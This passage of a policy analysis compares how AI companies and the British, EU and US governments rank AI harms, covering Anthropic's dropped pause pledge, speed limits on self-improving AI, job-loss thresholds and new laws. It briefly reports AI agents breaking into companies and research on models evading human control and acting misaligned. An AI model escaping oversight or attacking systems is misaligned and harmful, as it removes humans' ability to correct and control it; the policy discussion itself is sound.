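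Anthropic has since done less than Amodei recommends. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he outlines a law with five elements, none of which concerns jobs: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the most advanced models. For the speed limit, he suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic will wait 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, though he says it may extend this.

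Suppose a company takes 120 days to produce each new model and makes no progress while it waits. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50 to 75 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

The issue is pressing for Anthropic because METR, its outside evaluator, found in November that AI was helping the company's models improve nearly twice as fast. Anthropic's capability threshold for AI research refers to AI doubling the rate of progress, and the company had tightened the definition in April after readers found it unclear. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article that relays a Financial Times report, says Anthropic activated part of its scaling policy that same month.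 The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, accused the company of racing towards AI that can build itself.

### How competition limits a ranking

A company can rank loss of control as the most urgent risk and still refuse to pause development if it believes a less careful rival would carry on. On paper, Anthropic's policy used to rule this out. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each level of capability with the precautions needed to keep the risk acceptable.

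Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy on 24 February. Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider it had dropped the commitment because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

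One person who pushed for Anthropic's change defended it on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. They wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. They also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that the promise was binding. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that if the policy depended on competitors, Anthropic could have said so in it, and that moving from an unconditional promise to a conditional one was a massive change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered such promises worthless.

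If a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead, the world may be less safe. But a promise to stop matters mainly when stopping would hurt the company, so the promise means little if the company can cancel it then.

The autumn's events support neither the harshest criticism nor the strongest defence. Anthropic delayed its next model nine months after dropping the commitment, and says no incident forced it to. So a company can slow down even when competitors have not agreed to. However, the known pauses in training lasted between 11 days and about two months, short enough for a leading company to recover from. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

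OpenAI proposes shared capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Companies could pass the first threshold only if people can still monitor their models effectively. A common measure would make it harder for a company to claim that its model was below a threshold, but it would not settle who enforces the thresholds.

Critics also say the companies create the competition they complain about. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull the others towards better safety practices, which he calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he repeats a list by Nathan Calvin, another critic, that includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI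 to speed up AI research. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, including strict biological filters and a delayed model. Moving 100 engineers to safety work is a sacrifice, but a small one compared with spending $500 billion on computing power.

### What the companies do about job loss

AI companies mostly treat job loss as a subject for research and public policy. In June 2025, Anthropic launched an Economic Futures Program that offers researchers grants of up to $50,000. That October, it published policy ideas ranging from help with retraining to taxes on AI use and national investment funds. It has since published economic scenarios, which Amodei cites in his September essay as part of the company's work on risk. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it would certify ten million Americans in AI skills by 2030, and announced a platform to match workers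 with employers.

Anthropic's contribution of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund is much larger, and would be worth about $100 billion at a $2 trillion valuation. But such a fund can support many causes and doesn't have to give priority to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

Unlike the safety frameworks, these programmes don't require companies to act on bad results. OpenAI has to strengthen its safeguards before release if tests show that a model can hack a well-protected system. It has no such obligation if research shows that a model can do most of a bookkeeper's work, and it can use that finding to sell the model.

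### Could job loss have a threshold?

Job loss could easily meet OpenAI's definition of severe economic damage. If four million people earning $50,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, they would lose $200 billion in wages, which is enough to qualify. Amodei has warned of unemployment of up to 20 per cent, or more than 30 million people in the United States. Some of the lost wages would reappear as lower prices or higher profits, so an economist would not count them all as damage. A company could still set the threshold high enough to allow for that.

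This ability can also be measured. OpenAI's GDPval test, published in September 2025, compares the work of AI models with that of professionals in 44 occupations. A company could set a threshold at the point where a model can do half the tasks in an occupation that employs a million people, as well as those workers do and at a tenth of the cost.

Deciding what should happen next is harder. A safeguard against cyberattacks blocks harmful requests and allows useful ones, but the request that displaces a bookkeeper also helps a small shop do its accounts, so refusing it would remove the benefit along with the harm.

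Withholding a model would also do little to prevent job loss if competitors sold a similar one. This is partly true of misuse, since a criminal can switch to a rival's chatbot. Competition alone therefore does not explain why companies set thresholds for weapons but not for job loss. Competition matters less for loss of control, because a company that keeps its own misaligned model in the laboratory prevents that model from escaping, whatever its rivals do.

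A threshold that required companies to give notice or pay would avoid most of these difficulties. Before releasing a model that passed the occupational test, a company might have to publish the results, give the government six months' warning or contribute to a fund for displaced workers. Officials could use the six months to prepare benefit offices, though that would not be enough time to retrain a profession.

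Another design would use actual employment instead of test results. Companies could, for example, have to pay whenever the employment gap for young workers in occupations exposed to AI widened by five percentage points in a year. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, just short of that threshold. If it had reached the threshold, the companies would have blamed interest rates or the market for graduates, and nobody could have said which company's model was responsible. A test before release avoids this argument over causes, but it counts jobs that a model could do even though employers may never use it for them.

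### Who should deal with job loss

There is a good case for leaving job loss to governments, which already collect taxes, pay benefits and regulate dismissals. They also have a mandate to weigh a bookkeeper's job against cheaper accounting for everyone else. Few people would want Sam Altman to decide which occupations deserve protection. Companies are better suited to risks that arise in their own training runs, which only they can monitor. On this view, companies leave job loss out of their frameworks because they lack the tools to deal with it, so the omission does not imply that job loss is unimportant.

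The opposing case is that companies have a commercial reason to prevent loss of control but none to prevent job loss, because employers buy AI partly to save on wages. Job loss is the major harm that companies profit from most directly, and the one for which they have accepted no limit. Companies also know before governments do what the next model can do and which tasks customers are handing over to it. A government that learns this only after release loses time it needed to prepare.

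Dividing the work between companies and governments makes sense for benefits and taxes, which companies should not run. It is a much weaker reason for companies to do nothing before release, because they can publish the results of an occupational test without any government powers, and doing so would cost little compared with monitoring that adds 20 per cent to a model's computing needs. The division also works only if governments raise enough tax from companies that can afford to lobby against it.

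## How governments rank AI harms through laws and institutions

By December 2026, ministers and legislators in Britain, the European Union and the United States had done a lot about hacking and weapons, something about AI agents escaping human control, and very little about job loss, which governments will have to deal with if AI companies don't. None of the three has published a full ranking of AI risks, so outsiders have to infer one from what they do.

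A binding duty with a penalty is the strongest sign that a government takes a harm seriously, because passing one takes legislative time and annoys the people it binds. A voluntary pledge is a weaker sign because it is much easier to secure. Postponing a duty suggests that the government thinks the harm can wait. A study or a request for data does not commit anyone to anything.

This scale can mislead. A study may be the right response to a harm that economists cannot yet measure well, such as the hiring gap for young workers. Older laws may already cover other harms. A scammer who uses a cloned voice commits fraud whether or not the statute mentions AI, so the lack of a new law on voice cloning is poor evidence that ministers don't care about the problem.

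### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for its early tests: abilities criminals or terrorists could misuse, effects on society, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of control. Effects on society included biased output, systemic discrimination and loss of privacy. In its launch announcement, the government promised to explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. Matt Clifford, who helped to organise that month's summit at Bletchley Park, told a parliamentary committee that he considered unacceptable bias a safety risk.

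The next government narrowed this remit. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department would handle through other programmes. The remit still covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, as well as the possibility that danger could come "from the models themselves". Kyle also added a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

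In a statement to Parliament, Kyle said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on". Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, made the same claim. The claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 document, which listed effects on society as one of four areas for testing, though it may fairly describe how the staff had spent their time. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, said he was "deeply concerned" about the change in focus, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

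The institute gave up less than its new name suggested, and bias is the only subject that clearly became a lower priority. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science (work that could help either medicine or weapons), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The last two continue part of its earlier work on society, and in June 2026 it was still advertising for an engineer on its Societal Impacts team. Research on loss of control also continued. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said that the institute was studying both models' ability to evade human control and their tendency to take misaligned actions.

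The agenda also explains how the institute chooses which risks to work on, which few public bodies do. The institute considers whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and whether a government-backed research organisation is best placed to work on the remedy. These criteria are versions of severity and tractability. Mass unemployment could easily meet the first, but a laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities can do little for people who lose their jobs.

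### British legislation after the summer's incidents

The institute is not a regulator and relies on companies to let it test their models. In July 2024 Labour promised legal requirements for developers of the most powerful models. About 20 months later there was still no bill or consultation, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported that in August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said ministers would consider binding rules if the voluntary arrangements stopped working.

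By then AI agents had broken into several companies, and on 12 October Narayan announced government plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to deal with "loss-of-control" risks. The plans include ways to report serious incidents and near misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* adds that the institute had resumed testing the newest American models, after the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the United States. The block shows that a foreign government can end voluntary access.

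Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected in the ITPro article *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that any duty to report might fall on the hospitals and power companies that AI agents attack rather than on the companies that build the agents.

A week later the government went further than she had expected. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a 19 October amendment meant to help officials find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. The amendment leaves much of the detail to later regulations. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) read the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Smith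 is right, Britain was moving from voluntary testing towards binding powers to address loss of control within four months of the Hugging Face break-in. No comparable British bill on job loss had appeared.

### The European Union's timetable

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for particular uses of AI. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of the most capable models can meet their legal duties, which apply whether or not they sign it.

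The code ranks harms by requiring developers to always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes these as categories that need "particular attention". CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must also look for other risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A developer therefore has to test whether its model can help with a cyberattack, but has more freedom to decide whether discrimination is serious enough to assess.

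This is partly because the chapter covers models, not the systems built from them, as the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) points out. Discrimination usually arises when somebody uses a model for a particular job, such as sorting applications. The Act has other rules for such uses, on a different timetable.

| Rules in the AI Act | When they apply | Highest fine (share of worldwide turnover) |
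|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring and reading workers' emotions | February 2025 | 7% |
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, firing and credit | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 3% |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 3% |

The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the original timetable, the European Commission would have gained the power to fine model developers on the same day that most high-risk duties began. The Omnibus delayed those duties by 16 months and left the Commission's powers over model developers in place.

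The EU may seem to put frontier risks (those of the most advanced models) ahead of discrimination and workplace harms. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool in 2027 will have fewer protections than the AI Act promised, while the developer of a model that helps hackers already faces a fine. The postponed rules also require employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

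But the first and heaviest penalties in the Act are for banned practices, most of which are present harms. Since February 2025, the Act has banned employers from using AI to read their staff's emotions, except in narrow cases such as safety. An employer that breaks this ban risks a fine more than twice as large as a careless model developer does. The Omnibus also bans AI-generated intimate images, another present harm, from December 2026. Europe's older laws on discrimination and personal data still apply to hiring tools during the delay.

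The Commission's reason for postponing the duties was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. These standards would explain, for example, how to test a hiring tool for bias. Some member states had also not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies would have had to guess how to comply, and might have had to pay a second time if they guessed wrong.

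That reason is credible, because a code for a handful of model developers is much easier to write than standards for thousands of companies in dozens of industries. But it doesn't fully justify the delay. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies for these standards in 2023, so the delay was partly a failure to finish them, and governments tend to push harder for what they want most. The EU probably didn't decide that workplace harms matter less, but people harmed by high-risk systems will still wait longer for protection. Job loss hardly features in the timetable. The Act regulates how employers use AI to choose whom to dismiss, but not how many workers they replace with it.

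### The American order on early access

President Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, October 2023) listed fraud, discrimination, disinformation, displaced workers and national security in a single sentence about AI's dangers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters. His administration later concentrated on one of these dangers when it addressed advanced models.

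Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find and exploit software flaws unusually fast, prompted this. According to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), it led the White House to speed up its existing work on AI policy, and officials met Dario Amodei in April to discuss it. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate over how to respond, between people worried about cyberattacks and people worried about burdening the industry.

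Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which are powerful enough to be covered. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. That part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. The order's binding instructions require federal agencies to strengthen their own defences and the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

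The order does not cover jobs, discrimination or biological weapons. A model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The order therefore ranks hacking above all other kinds of misuse.

Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. Whether 30 days is enough depends on how quickly officials can fix the weaknesses a model finds. Narayan said in his October speech that Britain's government had cut the time it took to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. A typical repair at the old speed would take longer than the 30 days' warning, but at the new speed officials could spend about three weeks looking for flaws and still fix them in time.

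### The White House accord

On 14 September, shortly after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump described the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Two weeks later he signed an accord on "Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

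The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It has no legal force. Its sponsor had just dismissed the danger, so the pledge is weak evidence that he now ranks it high. It may reflect the public alarm that month more than a change of mind. The auditors could still matter because they might publish problems that companies would otherwise keep to themselves.

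### State laws on developers and employers

States have gone further than the federal government on both frontier models and employment. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, and Illinois followed with SB 315. Like the companies' own safety frameworks, the California law leaves out job loss, and it doesn't count lost wages of any size as catastrophic harm. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, through causes such as weapons or a model that evades control.

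California has also banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on the subject in October 2025. The ban covers ordinary employers and forbids a practice outright, so it imposes a stronger duty than the frontier laws, which mostly require a few very large companies to explain themselves.

However, the ban on fully automated decisions deals with a different harm from job loss. It protects workers from decisions that nobody has checked, such as an automatic dismissal based on faulty productivity scores, but it doesn't stop employers from replacing workers with AI. If a call centre replaced 200 people with AI agents, the ban wouldn't apply as long as a manager made the decision, and a manager almost certainly would.

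Three states require employers to say whether AI played a part in layoffs. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) cites Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. The firm found that by the end of November, US employers had blamed AI for 21 per cent of the job cuts it counted, or 142,393, up from 54,694 at the same point in 2025. Employers choose which reason to give, so part of the rise could be because AI has become a fashionable explanation. A company that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI, while one that fears a boycott may prefer to blame the economy. A legal duty to disclose would discourage companies from hiding AI's role more than from exaggerating it.

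The federal government may override some state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding some grants (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A House proposal would replace state rules on how companies build models but keep state rules on how people use them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). States would therefore lose authority over frontier safety, but California's firing ban would probably remain.

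### Job loss in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed a good deal about jobs, from collecting statistics to taxing AI companies.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Jobs Clarity Act (autumn 2025) | Warner and Hawley | Make large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs |
| Workforce Transparency Act | Warner and Budd | Collect data from companies that volunteer it |
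| Economy of the Future Commission Act | Warner and Rounds | Set up a commission to propose measures for workers |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act (September 2026) | Kelly | Tax AI companies to pay for training and a stronger safety net |
| Longer unemployment benefits (October 2026) | Wyden | Double benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment jumps |

None of these bills had become law by the start of December, and any that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse. The first three would mainly produce information, which would be useful because much of the dispute over young workers comes from poor data. Hampton Roads Messenger's *Bipartisan Senators Push for Federal Data on AI* reports that nine senators from both parties wrote to the statistical agencies, asking them to find out how many hires, vacancies and layoffs are directly related to AI.

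Under the voluntary version, companies that have replaced the most people have the most reason to stay out, and the bill bars officials from holding a refusal against them. If half of all companies stayed out and they accounted for most of the layoffs, the database would understate AI's harm to jobs. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the bill's supporters.

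Senator Mark Kelly's bill would do more and cost the industry more. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) lists endorsements from two large unions, the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, and from Jason Goldman, a former White House official who helped build early internet platforms. Goldman says he watched policy arrive "years after the consequences did", and he supports the bill because it would protect workers before the disruption.

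Senator Ron Wyden's bill, described in CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, would respond to a jump in unemployment whatever the cause. Nobody would have to prove that AI was responsible, which is a problem with most ideas for compensating workers. But the bill would miss the harm with the best evidence so far, which is reduced hiring of young workers. If companies hire fewer 23-year-olds, the overall unemployment rate may barely move, and graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim benefits.

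Bills on loss of control had not become law either. The FRONTIER Act would require audits and incident reports and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Other members of Congress proposed mandatory shutdown systems and a ban on superintelligence. Saxena reported in September that the House had not yet voted on any part of the bipartisan package that the FRONTIER Act came from.

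Congress has so far passed no law that ranks loss of control above job loss, but the proposed bills would create different powers. Several bills on loss of control would let officials stop a company from developing or running a model. The main job bills would study the losses or pay for them, and none would let anyone prevent a layoff. This difference may well be justified, since stopping a dangerous training run does less damage to everyone else than stopping a business from saving money.

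The AI measures with the best prospects in late 2026 concerned neither harm. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House leaders of both parties also backed using the annual defence bill to limit chip sales to China.

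The November elections could change this because Democrats won both houses, though a Republican president can still veto their bills. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Lau, Frame and colleagues note that Representative Lori Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI that helps build its successors, and to let states keep stricter laws.

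### From Bletchley to New Delhi

International AI summits initially focused on safety, then broadened their agenda. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Scully (2023), then a technology minister, described it to Parliament as the first of its kind. The 28 participating countries and the EU signed a declaration that singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation and raised the problem of keeping advanced AI under control. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the hosts added innovation and inclusion to the agenda alongside safety.

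France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and made the future of work one of its main themes. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, partly, in Britain's case, because it said the statement did not deal adequately with national security. Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute three days after the summit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*.

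India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, had the motto "people, planet and progress". Safe and trusted AI was one of seven working themes, alongside skills, inclusion and economic development.

The titles of governments' international AI meetings shifted from loss of control towards jobs and growth in just over two years, partly because each host chose its own theme. India's interests differ from Britain's. It has a large workforce in software and office services that AI could displace, and it wants cheap access to the technology. The meetings also produce declarations, which are easy to make, while the same governments were giving new powers and staff to security bodies at home. All of the meetings took place before the Hugging Face break-in.

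### Do governments favour security harms?

TechTarget suggests that the domestic pattern arises because cyberattacks and weapons fit governments' existing security institutions, so officials can quickly see who should handle them. Discrimination, job loss and concentrated power come from separate decisions by many organisations, and often nobody is clearly responsible for addressing them.

Governments often handle AI risks through security laws and institutions. American officials put the NSA in charge of deciding which models matter, British ministers are dealing with loss of control through a cybersecurity bill, and American legislators hope to pass chip controls in a defence bill. Campaigners have adopted the language of security too. ControlAI, a non-profit, drafted a British bill to ban superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September. According to Mondaq's *Will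 The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system able to do "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom". The bill has little chance of passing, but ControlAI evidently thought this wording would help.

Job loss also falls under existing institutions. Every rich country has a labour ministry and benefit offices, some of them older than its intelligence agencies. If having a responsible institution were enough to get a risk early attention, unemployment would have got it. The claim must therefore be that security bodies in particular attract action, and there are other possible reasons for that.

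Visible incidents explain much of the timing. Mythos came before the June order, the Stop Rogue AI Act's sponsors cited Hugging Face, and the British amendments followed a series of break-ins. Incidents explain the original order of priority less well, because Kyle had renamed the institute and the EU had published its code before Anthropic detected the espionage campaign of September 2025. The two explanations also overlap, because security agencies know how to investigate break-ins. A hiring gap is harder to notice because it doesn't happen on a particular date, and the people it harms may never learn of it.

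Lobbying explains why the rules are mild better than it explains which harms they cover. The June order's waiting period shrank by two-thirds between draft and signature, and leading AI companies supported the jobs bill that relies on volunteers. But companies have reasons to resist costly rules on any harm, including cyberattacks. Showing that lobbying changed how governments rank the harms would require comparing how hard companies fought each bill, and few such comparisons exist.

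The remaining explanation is that other departments already handle job loss and discrimination, so a list of new AI laws makes these problems look more neglected than they are. This is fairly convincing for discrimination. Giella quotes an employment lawyer who says that courts are letting claims go ahead against companies that sell hiring software, such as Workday, and that employers remain responsible for the outcome. Kyle's department also kept its programmes on bias when the institute gave up the subject. The explanation is less convincing for job loss. Governments designed unemployment benefits for ordinary recessions, and the US Labor Department's most visible preparation for AI is a project to collect data.

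The MIT FutureTech panel ranked concentration of power among the five most severe risks, but few of the new rules are aimed at it. Both the institutional and the incident explanations predict this. No ministry is obviously responsible for concentration of power, and competition authorities deal with monopolies but not with a company or a president using AI to escape democratic control. It has also produced no dated incident comparable to a break-in.

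Cost may matter more than any of these. Kyle could rename an institute and Trump could sign an order or an accord without a legislative vote, and none of these steps cost much. Giving a million Americans an extra 26 weeks of benefits at $450 a week would cost $11.7 billion, which Congress would have to approve. Ministers could therefore act on cyberattacks first even if they thought job loss was just as serious. If this is right, job loss will remain a lower priority until unemployment rises enough to force a vote. That might be soon enough for benefits, which Congress can raise quickly, but it would be too late for anything that takes years to build.
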